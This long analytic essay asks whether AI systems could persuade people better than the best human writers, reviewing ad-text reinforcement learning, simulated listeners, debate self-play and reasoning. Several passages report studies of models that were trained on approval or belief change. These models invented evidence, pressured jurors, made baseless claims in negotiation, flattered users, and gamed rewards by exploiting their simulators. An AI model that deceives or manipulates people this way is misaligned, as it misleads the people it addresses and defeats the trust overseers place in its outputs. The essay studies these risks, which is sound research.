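A single text could probably be modestly more persuasive than the best that humans write. In *Levers*, a static message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points. If such messages varied as much around their average as campaign advertisements do, the best of 100 would move people by about 14 points, close to the 15.9 points estimated for "maximal persuasion" in whole conversations. The 14-point figure is probably too high, because 100 drafts by one model resemble each other more than advertisements by 51 campaigns do. Doubling the average effect would be far from mind control, but it would still count as superhuman if the best human writers couldn't match it.

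A long relationship could leave much more room. Kamenica and Gentzkow's theorem assumes that the persuader can change only what people believe, not what they gain or lose by acting. A companion that people talk to every day can offer or withdraw approval and affection, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. The companion could also renew an effect that would otherwise fade over months. Cults suggest that this kind of influence can be very strong for some people, but no experiment has measured how strong a model's influence could become.

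With a mass audience, most of the gain comes from reaching more people rather than from better wording. Lynn Vavreck, a political scientist who studies campaign advertising, said in The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* that "there are no game-changers" and that what matters is the volume of advertising, not how artful any one ad is. AI makes volume cheap, but Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten controls on who can contact whom.

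Unlike a single conversation, mass persuasion could also influence what everyone in a group expects of the others. For example, someone may join a strike only if they expect their colleagues to join, and a system could talk privately to all of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that their method doesn't extend easily to cases where people care about each other's actions and receive private messages. Experiments on AI persuasion haven't tested such cases, because they measure opinions and choices that each person can settle alone.

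## Can training on readers' reactions take writing past imitation?

Training on readers' reactions could take a model past imitation, because it scores a text by how readers respond rather than by how closely it resembles human writing. Suppose a model writes two appeals for a food bank. One resembles existing appeals and gets 3 readers in 100 to donate. The other opens in a way that no charity has tried and gets 5. Pre-training would give the unusual opening a low probability, but reinforcement learning on donations would raise it.

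Training can only reward texts that the model produces, so it can't reinforce an opening the model would never write. The score also usually comes from a reward model, whose prediction of people's reactions is a guess when a text is unlike those it was trained on.

Advertisers were the first to use the method widely, because online advertising records a reaction to every view at no extra cost. In *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023) credit Hughes and colleagues with pioneering it in 2019, when they used a model's click predictions as the reward for writing search advertisements. Of the 24 papers that Murakami and colleagues reviewed most closely, 88% had an author from industry.

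### How Meta trained AdLlama

The best-documented example is AdLlama, a Meta model described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). When an advertiser types an advertisement, AdLlama suggests rewordings, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. The advertiser can run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

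The first models behind this tool learned by imitation. Meta fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on rewritten advertisements. A larger model wrote the first set of examples, and contractors later added more, following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten". The training did not take into account whether the rewritten advertisements worked.

To learn what did work, Jiang and colleagues used records from advertisers who had run several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, which gave them about 7 million pairs in which only the text differed and one text had a higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click). Pairing matters because a restaurant and an estate agent attract different numbers of clicks whatever their advertisements say. Jiang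 and colleagues also tried a reward model that predicted the click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

The reward model gives each text a score, r, and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the first text gets more clicks:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two texts have equal scores, each one's predicted chance of winning is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the actual winners get higher probabilities. On pairs it had not seen, the trained reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Some errors come from noise in the click records. At a click-through rate of 3%, 2,000 views produce about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so the worse text sometimes wins by luck and even a perfect judge would get some pairs wrong.

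In the last step, the imitation model wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the writing model to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the text the model writes, and β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The predicted reward, r, pushes the model towards text that should attract clicks. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the imitation model. Penalising this makes the model less likely to drift into strange text that the reward model overrates. The length penalty counteracts a tendency to write increasingly long advertisements.

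The drift penalty also determines how far the model can go beyond imitation. Leaving length aside, the exact solution to this objective gives each text a probability proportional to

p(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β),

where p is the imitation model's probability. Suppose the imitation model uses a familiar pitch 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual pitch scores one point higher. With β = 0.5, the trained model would use the unusual pitch about 45% of the time, and with β = 0.25, about 86%. Even a text that the imitation model would hardly ever write can become the most likely one if its score is high enough.

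### What the test on advertisers found

Between 16 February and 25 April 2024, Jiang and colleagues ran an experiment with 34,849 American advertisers. They randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest the imitation model it was trained from. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% (p = 0.03), from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about 0.7% to 13%. Both models had 7 billion parameters, so the gain can't be due to size.

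Even this figure doesn't isolate the quality of the writing. It covers every advertiser in the experiment, including those who ignored the suggestions, so the effect of the suggested texts may have been larger. On the other hand, advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8. Because Meta's system favours the versions that do best, having more to choose from could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better.

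The experiment also doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than a good copywriter, because nobody gave a professional the same task. The imitation model was a fairly weak baseline, because it had learned from rewrites that followed style instructions rather than from advertisements that had attracted many clicks. A better imitation model might have closed some of the gap.

A click also doesn't show that a reader's mind has changed, since people may click out of curiosity and then decide they don't want the product. Jiang and colleagues themselves treat clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal.

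### Later systems in use

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, made a more direct comparison with human writing. They compared machine-written product titles on Alibaba's shopping platform with titles written by merchants or the platform. They tried several methods, each on a million products, using models of the same size, and showed both sets of titles to shoppers for two weeks.

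| Method | Machine titles that beat the human one | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions, no extra training | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the style of one good example | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the titles with the most clicks per view | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Standard preference training | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| Preference training weighted by the size and reliability of each win | 60.2% | +4.76% |

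Preference training pairs each winning machine title with the human title it beat, and makes the winner more probable relative to the loser without a separate reward model. Copying the winners barely improved on the human titles, while preference training gained roughly four to five times as much. This fits the result from political conversation, where copying successful examples added little and selection by a reward model added more.

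These results show that feedback from readers can help a model outperform ordinary human writing, at least for product titles. They are weaker evidence that a model can outperform the best human writing, since Chen, Ren and colleagues describe the human titles as informative but often stuffed with keywords. The gain shrank to 1.11% when the platform used the system for all its traffic.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, has trained a model on an outcome closer to what advertisers want. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that included predicted conversions, meaning views that lead to a click and then to a purchase or another action the advertiser pays for. In live use, RELATE raised the conversion rate by 9.19% over an older production model. A model fine-tuned on successful advertisements raised it by 5.25%. If the two figures are comparable, reinforcement learning raised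 the conversion rate about 3.7% above what imitation had achieved (1.0919 / 1.0525 ≈ 1.037). The test included no human copywriters.

Negotiation comes closer to persuasion in the usual sense, because the other person can argue back. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, 2025) trained a model to call hotel managers for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel agency, and ask them to lower their prices. In a test on 9,653 real conversations, 25.26% of the model's price requests ended in agreement, compared with 19.32% for the older dialogue system. Zeng and colleagues describe this as comparable to human staff's performance.

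But this model's reward came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, a second language model acting as a judge, and fixed rules, not from the hotels' decisions. The model learned what experts thought a good negotiator would say, so a result near the level of human staff is about what we would expect.

One of the paper's examples of improved negotiation is also a warning, because the model may have made a claim with no basis. It tells a hotel for video gamers that several nearby competitors have already cut their prices, but according to the published instructions, the model was given only the target price and the current price.

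### When a higher score no longer means better text

When Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama for longer, its predicted reward kept rising, but its text became irrelevant or repetitive. They dealt with this over-optimisation by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the model.

Much of a high score can be error. As a rough estimate, if predicted and recorded click-through rates both followed bell curves, picking the winner 57% of the time would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22. A text scoring 3 standard deviations above average would then be only about 0.7 standard deviations above average in actual click-through rate. The true correlation is probably higher, because some of the errors come from noise in the records. But the estimate assumes the reward model judges unusual texts as well as typical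 ones, which is unlikely.

This is a serious problem for going beyond human writing, because the reward model is least reliable on texts least like the training data. A stronger drift penalty gives some protection against the reward model's errors, but it also keeps the language model closer to imitation.

In RELATE, Wang and colleagues first trained a version of the model with rewards only for suitable length and format, then added predicted conversions to the reward. The figures below are from the same point in training.

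| What earned a reward | Predicted conversion rate | Diversity score | Semantic quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Length, format and predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| All of RELATE's goals | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Semantic quality covers correctness, relevance and compliance with advertising rules. Rewarding conversions, length and format made the text more repetitive and less accurate or relevant. The full system corrected this but lost about three quarters of the gain in predicted conversions. Some of that gain may not have been real, because the conversions were the reward model's own predictions.

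A score that comes directly from people may still reward the wrong thing. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

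OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive reaction. OpenAI wrote in its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

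Approval is a poor measure of persuasion because a model can earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with the reader, which leaves the reader's opinion unchanged or strengthens it. If models were scored on opinion change instead, agreement alone would not be rewarded, although flattery might still be if it made people more receptive.

### Text that convinces without being right

Murakami and colleagues describe an early example from advertising of what can happen when the reward doesn't depend on accuracy. When researchers left out a reward they had added to discourage unsupported but attractive phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site", the share of texts with unsupported claims rose significantly.

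*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. In one experiment, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After the model was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model based on general user preferences, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, but its accuracy hardly improved. They accepted its wrong answers 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7% before the training.

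The model invented evidence both before and after this training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before the training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

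These figures would be strong evidence that training on human reactions makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, but they may not be reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of the results. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, though Chandna and colleagues say in their post on ICLR Blogposts that they are not questioning the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

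*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence, using 1,221 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court. One language model acted as the prosecutor and another as a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction. It was rewarded almost entirely for how much it raised the juror's stated probability of convicting.

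A model with 4 billion parameters played a prosecutor trying to persuade a stubborn juror, who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%. The model raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards, out of a possible 90. The number of invented claims also rose, from about one per case to more than six. The trained model put more pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". It also made more false claims in settings it had not been trained on, including selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

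Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 conversations and found that misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the methods most strongly associated with larger changes in belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so the model could adopt whichever successful methods were easiest to find.

Some of the invented claims were apparently errors rather than deliberate deceit. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims they had invented were true. As training went on, the inventions became easier to recognise, but the models got worse at recognising them. Training a model to detect false claims did not reliably make it more honest. The best compromise combined guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest methods.

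Because the juror was also a language model, these results don't show how people would respond. A real juror might find a request to "update your belief" odd. The same caution applies to *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful.

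The effect was milder in the *Levers* experiments, which used real people. Selecting replies with a reward model reduced accuracy only slightly. But this method only chose between existing drafts. Training changes the writing model over many rounds, so the model has more opportunity to find and repeat whatever raises the score.

### Why long arguments are harder than advertisements

Clicks provide free, immediate and plentiful training data, but changes of opinion don't. AdLlama's training drew on about 5.5 million human-written texts with at least 2,000 views each, or at least 11 billion views in total. At $2.50 per person, the price Hewitt and colleagues assumed for testing campaign advertisements, paying that many readers would cost $27.5 billion. Researchers learn more from a before-and-after rating than from a single view, so they wouldn't need nearly as many. Still, the reward model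 in *Levers* learned from only tens of thousands of conversations.

Even clicks can be too noisy to train on when each product gets few views. In an early attempt, Chen, Ren and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 pairs of titles, but its titles beat the human ones only 42.1% of the time. Many of the products had attracted few views in two weeks of testing. A model trained on pairs with at most 100 views per product later picked the better title 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for a model trained on pairs with more than 500 views per product. An experiment on opinions would rarely have hundreds of readers for every draft.

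Long texts also make it harder to learn what worked. Wang and colleagues could penalise the words in an advertisement that broke a rule or repeated an overused phrase, but they could only apply the predicted conversion rate to the advertisement as a whole. If a 2,000-word essay of perhaps a hundred sentences shifts readers' opinions by 5 points, that single score doesn't show whether the opening story, a statistic in the middle or the answer to an objection was responsible. The model has to learn this from many essays that differ in many ways at once.

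Waiting to measure lasting effects would slow training further. Most of the effect of a political conversation disappears within months, so a score collected minutes afterwards mainly rewards short-lived changes. A developer who wanted lasting persuasion might have to wait half a year for each round of scores, and by then a newer model would probably be available.

The people who provide feedback may also be unrepresentative. Users choose whether to press a thumbs-up button, and paid participants read to the end because they are paid. Training on paid readers' reactions would do little to teach a model how to hold the attention of people who could stop at any time. Click records can be biased too. The Meta tool that supplied AdLlama's training pairs automatically looks for the most successful version while an advertisement runs, so the two texts in a pair may have reached somewhat different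 people.

AdLlama also learned from a single round of past data, all of it on human-written texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training on the results of machine-written advertisements could help a model discover formats that nobody has used. Chen, Ren and colleagues tried something close to this by training on shoppers' reactions to machine-written titles. A shopper can judge a title in a second or two, but for political essays, each round would need a new group of people to read each essay in full and rate their opinions before and after.

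## Can simulated readers or self-play replace real ones?

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, far surpassed the best human Go players without any human feedback. It began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Its network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search through possible continuations then found better moves than the network would have picked alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict those moves and the winner of each game. After three days and about 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A similar network that DeepMind trained to imitate expert players predicted human moves better but played worse.

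Self-play worked in Go because the rules give an exact score, which stayed reliable even in positions no human had ever reached. Persuasion has no such rules. Whether a message worked depends on what happens in a reader's head, and two models can't determine that by talking to each other. Anyone who wants millions of cheap practice rounds therefore needs a substitute for the reader. Researchers have tried a language model that plays the listener, rewards based on such a model's internal probabilities, and equations that describe how people change their beliefs.

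### A language model that plays the listener

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B to persuade a larger listener model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 2,700 claims from collections of human arguments, including r/ChangeMyView. The listener rated its support for each claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and reinforcement learning rewarded the persuader for raising that rating. The listener's parameters stayed fixed. Cheng and You then tested the persuader on two listeners not used in training.

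| Listener | Gain before training | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B, new | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, new | 0.80 | 0.86 |

These are average gains over three rounds of messages for one of the two training algorithms tested. The other gave similar results. Because the persuader also improved against new listeners, it can't have learned only the quirks of one model. But it remained far behind the leading models of the time. Without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved the Llama listener by 1.04 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.27. With a single message, training raised the small model's gain against that listener only from −0.01 to 0.03, so the study provides little evidence that this method produces better static messages.

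The choice of listener mattered more than the training. The untrained 3B model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama, so a large gain may only mean that the listener was easy to persuade.

To check the listener, 45 people reviewed 149 conversations. Their ratings indicated that the Llama model changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. But a person might still have responded differently, and Cheng and You didn't test whether their trained model could persuade people.

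### Rewards from the listener's probabilities

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which message helped. Researchers can question a simulated listener after every message without affecting the conversation, so they can estimate each message's effect. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a temporary copy of the conversation after each reply and asked the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener was now more open to the proposal. They read the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" rather than having it write an answer.

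Each question gets a score of P(yes) − P(no), which runs from −1 to 1. If B_t is the average of the three scores after turn t, the persuader's reward for that turn is

(B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2.

For example, if a message containing a concrete plan raises the average from −0.9 to 0.5, that message earns a reward of 0.7. The persuader also received a reward for the final outcome, from +3 for full agreement to −3 for refusal, and a separate model scored the persuader's strategy.

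The persuader was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and the listener was a 14-billion-parameter version with a hidden character. In one scenario, the listener is a doctor who resists a new sepsis protocol because he helped develop the old one and fears that a change would reopen a review of past complications. Adding the probability rewards made a large difference on 120 new scenarios.

| Persuader | Conversations ending in full agreement |
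|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without special training | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on outcome and strategy | 35.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on outcome, strategy and probabilities | 52.5% |

The trained model usually opened with questions about the listener's concerns, then moved on to specific plans and requests for a decision. Its main gain came from conversations that would otherwise have ended undecided, but refusals also rose, from 4.2% before training to 9.2% after.

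Liu and colleagues also tried two unfamiliar listeners on 60 of the scenarios. The trained model won full agreement from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of conversations and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%, compared with 38% and 28% for the best untrained persuader. These results are limited evidence of a general skill because all the listeners followed the same written instructions. They were told to agree once the persuader had resolved every concern, and to end the conversation if the persuader kept repeating the same points. The persuader's instructions gave matching advice, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that success partly measures how well a system follows that advice. The skill worked on other models acting out the same script, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it on people.

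### Equations for how people change their minds

Instead of relying on a language model's own idea of how people respond, researchers can give it a rule. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took several such rules from psychology and economics. One of them, Grether's model, describes how a juror's belief in a defendant's guilt responds to evidence:

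new odds of guilt = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds of guilt)^α.

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. The juror is perfectly rational when α and β both equal 1. A β below 1 means the juror underreacts to evidence, and an α below 1 means the juror gives too little weight to their prior beliefs.

Suppose three jurors each put the probability of guilt at 30%, and the prosecution presents evidence with a strength of 4. A rational juror moves to 63%, one with β = 0.5 moves only to 46%, and one with α = 0.5 and β = 1 moves to 72%. If conviction requires a belief of 50%, the evidence convinces the first and third jurors but not the second.

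Cheng, Shen and colleagues applied the rules to 1,102 cases from the Old Bailey, the London court whose records Wei and colleagues also used. Large models could follow the rules fairly well from written instructions, but small ones couldn't, so the researchers trained three small models with a reward for matching the belief that the equation predicted. Training reduced the average error by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range, but the error was still 17 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model.

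They also trained small models as prosecutors, with GPT-5-mini playing the court. Some trained only against rational listeners and others against a mixture of types. On a mixed audience, the second group did better:

| Prosecutor | Before training | Trained on rational listeners | Trained on mixed listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 40.6 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.8 | 39.7 | 44.3 |
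| Mistral 7B | 36.1 | 44.5 | 45.6 |

The figures are average changes in the court's belief, in percentage points, out of a possible 50. Without training, GPT-5-mini averaged 40.6 as a prosecutor. A mixed audience probably helps because a trick that works on only one kind of listener gets less reward. A theorem by De Clippel and Zhang, which Cheng, Shen and colleagues cite, also supports variety because it implies that no single assumption about how people update their beliefs gives the best strategy for every audience.

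The researchers also compared their simulated listeners with real, though very old, court verdicts. They used the verdicts to estimate α and β for each of 446 court sessions. On ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80.2% of the verdicts when it followed the equation and 71.1% when it followed a description of the court's character. The equation also helped four other models, but two Llama models did slightly worse with it. The researchers apparently estimated α and β from the same sessions they tested, so some of the equation's advantage may come from being fitted to those verdicts.

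A more basic limitation is that the equations predict how far a belief moves once the strength of the evidence is known, but not how strong a particular sentence will seem to a reader. Cheng, Shen and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate how strong the evidence was. When 35 people reviewed its ratings, they changed 229 of the 435, although the original and corrected ratings were still fairly well correlated (about 0.65 for the prosecution). Two wordings of the same fact may differ only in how strong they make it seem, so the simulation still depends on a language model's judgement to compare styles.

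### Debate between copies of a model

Debate looks more like Go. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy. The opponent improves along with the model, so the task stays difficult.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used self-play to train models to debate questions about long passages of text. Language model judges answered more accurately after debates between models trained to win. The researchers found no such benefit when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent. A likely reason is that an opponent can expose false claims, which makes lying a worse strategy. Debate training might therefore avoid some of the accuracy loss that other persuasion training causes.

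It is much less clear whether winning debates makes a model better at persuading people. The debated questions had right answers, unlike most political questions. Much of the skill in a debate is also in answering the other side, but someone reading a static message sees only one side. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, even elite human debaters were only slightly more persuasive than successful amateurs, which gives some reason to doubt that debating skill carries over.

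Self-play keeps the opponent strong, but it doesn't improve the judge. This isn't a problem in Go, where the rules decide the winner. In persuasion, if the judge gives too much credit to confident language or long lists, both copies of the model will learn to use them, and their arguments may keep getting better at winning over the judge without becoming more persuasive to people.

### Do simulated readers respond as people do?

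All these methods assume that simulated readers respond roughly as real ones do. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) introduces *PersuasionBench*, a set of tests whose results suggest that models are poor at this without special training. The researchers collected pairs of similar tweets that the same company had posted within 45 days of each other, where one tweet had received far more likes than the other. GPT-4o identified the more popular tweet about 57% of the time, or about 61% when given ten examples first, while GPT-3.5 did no better than chance (50%).

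The researchers then trained a model with only 13 billion parameters on real tweets and their likes. It picked the more popular tweet 76% to 81% of the time, even for companies and periods that weren't in its training data. People's reactions can therefore be predicted much better than GPT-4o predicted them, but a model apparently needs data on those reactions to do it well.

Singh and colleagues also found that models were better at writing popular tweets than at recognising them. But the judge was another model trained on the same data, including the test examples, so the result is only simulated. According to its ratings, the more popular human tweets would beat GPT-4o's about 64% of the time. (The paper's summary gives GPT-4o's loss rate as only 36%, which contradicts these ratings.) Models trained on the tweets scored higher than the popular human tweets on two of the twelve writing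 tasks, but by only 2 and 14 rating points, equivalent to winning 50% and 52% of comparisons. Likes also measure popularity rather than changed opinions.

In a newer study, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested directly whether models can predict changes of mind, and the results were similar. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, read each reply separately and judged whether it would change the poster's mind. Their agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Because half of the replies had succeeded, the models were right 54% to 59% of the time.

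These scores partly reflect noise in the human data. A poster might have missed a good reply, or been in no mood to concede, and no simulator could predict that. Noise could also explain why the models agreed with each other much more than with people. But it doesn't explain why the models and the people responded to different features:

- Replies with more words that weren't in the original post were more likely to change a person's mind, but less likely to change a model's.
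- Confident words such as "certainly" helped with people and made no clear difference to models.
- Words such as "we" and "our" made models less likely to change their minds, with no clear effect on people.
- Models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

The first difference is a particular problem for anyone trying to go beyond imitation. A persuader trained on these models would learn to stay close to what the listener had already said, even though people respond better to something new.

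The models also differed greatly in how easily they changed their minds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged that about 80% of the replies would succeed and GLM-4.7 about 32%, while 50% actually did. All eight models became harder to persuade when Chen, Chen and Li asked them to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompts among the known problems of simulated users, along with bias and a tendency to drift out of character.

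Language models can seem better at simulating people's survey answers than at simulating how an argument changes their opinions. Chen, Chen and Li cite earlier work in which models reproduced the opinions of demographic groups fairly well, though other work found that they misrepresented some groups and topics. A model that correctly predicts that most people in a group oppose a tax may still fail to predict which argument would change their minds. Survey answers are common in training text, while records of the same person's opinion before and after reading an argument are much rarer.

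In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) collected such records by asking people to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half hardly changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early in the conversation, then partly drifted back. An ordinary language model playing the listener failed to reproduce these patterns and responded too much to a naive persuader.

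Their alternative is a simulated listener that keeps track of a small network of related beliefs. For example, someone's view on whether social media make people stupid might depend partly on whether they think short videos reduce attention spans. The listener splits each message into separate claims, adjusts the beliefs each claim concerns, and then has a language model write a reply that fits the new beliefs. It scored 81 on a human-likeness scale from 0 to 100, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulated listener.

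Those scores came from another language model, GPT-5.4, which may itself be wrong about how people behave. For training, it is more worrying that the ranking of leading models as persuaders depended on which simulated listener they faced. If the choice of simulator affects which model scores as more persuasive, it will also affect which changes count as improvements.

Making a simulated listener more stubborn can create other problems. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), researchers told simulated potential donors to resist persuasion, but dropped the instruction because the replies became biased and repetitive.

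### How a persuader exploits its simulator

A persuader can learn to exploit its simulated reader without intending to. If the reader overreacts to something, messages that contain it will score well, and training will make the persuader produce more of them.

An obvious weakness of simulated listeners is that they may accept evidence they can't check. Cheng, Shen and colleagues ran one game in which a model played a con artist and another played a target with $100 to spend. As the con artist, GPT-OSS-120B described a new report on a charity and a sponsor who would match donations, and cited an "attached screenshot" and a signed email. The game was text only, so there was no attachment. The target gave $20, then raised its donation to $30, and called the evidence credible. Many people would have asked to see the attachment. Nobody had trained GPT-OSS-120B on this game, but training would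 reward such messages whenever they worked, much as it taught Wei and colleagues' prosecutors to invent evidence.

Exploitation can show up as a score that rises in training but falls on new scenarios. Liu and colleagues saw this when they doubled the weight of the probability rewards. The rate of full agreement during training peaked at 58%, compared with 52% at the original weight. But on new scenarios, the best version with the doubled weight reached 30.0%, compared with 52.5% at the original weight. As training with the doubled weight continued, the rate on new scenarios fell from 25.0% to 17.5% while training results kept improving.

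Asking open questions raised the probability rewards more than any other move, but had no significant effect on whether the listener agreed. Explaining who would do what, and by when, increased agreement the most but lowered the probability rewards. The persuader could therefore get a higher reward by seeming to understand the listener than by getting agreement. Both measures came from the same simulated listener. With real people, there would be a further gap between what the simulated listener agrees to and what they agree to.

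Testing a persuader on several simulators can reveal that it has learned the quirks of one, but is much less likely to reveal a weakness that all language models share. If they all rate replies higher when the replies stay close to the original post, a persuader that exploits this will transfer well across simulators and still fail with people.

### Correcting the simulator with people

Occasional tests on people could catch these errors. A developer could train the persuader against a simulator, show the persuader's latest messages to real readers, retrain the simulator on their reactions, and repeat. The messages have to be recent because training pushes the persuader towards messages that the current simulator overrates, and older data may contain none like them.

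Suppose that in each round the developer shows 1,000 messages to 20 people each and recruits a control group of the same total size. If people's answers vary by 20 points, the standard error of the messages' average effect is

20 × √(2 / 20,000) = 0.2 points.

That is precise enough to show whether a 5-point gain on the simulator is real. It would cost $100,000 at Hewitt and colleagues' price of $2.50 a person. Each message's effect would remain very uncertain, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the simulator would have to learn from patterns across many messages.

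There is good evidence that a simulator trained on human reactions can help. The reward model in the *Levers* experiments was effectively a simulated reader trained on conversations with people, and using it to select replies made open models more persuasive to real participants. Neither Cheng and You, nor Liu and colleagues, nor Cheng, Shen and colleagues have comparable evidence for their trained persuaders.

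A large developer could afford to correct the simulator repeatedly, but the process would be slow compared with self-play in Go. If each round of recruiting readers, collecting their ratings and retraining took a week, the developer could correct the simulator about 50 times a year, for $5 million. In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself and got a correct result from each one.

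## Do reasoning and search before writing make a text more persuasive?

Training on mathematics is the closest that language models have come to self-play in Go, because a computer can check answers without a human judge. Developers use these checks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, often eight. A short program gives each attempt a 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and a 0 if it doesn't. If two of the eight are right, training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. For programming problems, the check is whether the code passes a set of tests.

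Attempts that work through a problem step by step are right more often, so training reinforces them, even though nobody tells the model how to reach the answer. Over many rounds, the model learns to work through problems at length in writing before it answers, including checking its steps and starting over. People call a model trained this way a reasoning model.

By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The models behind such results were first trained to predict human text, so a model that starts by imitating people can still surpass the best of them at tasks where answers are easy to check.

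### New ability or more reliable ability?

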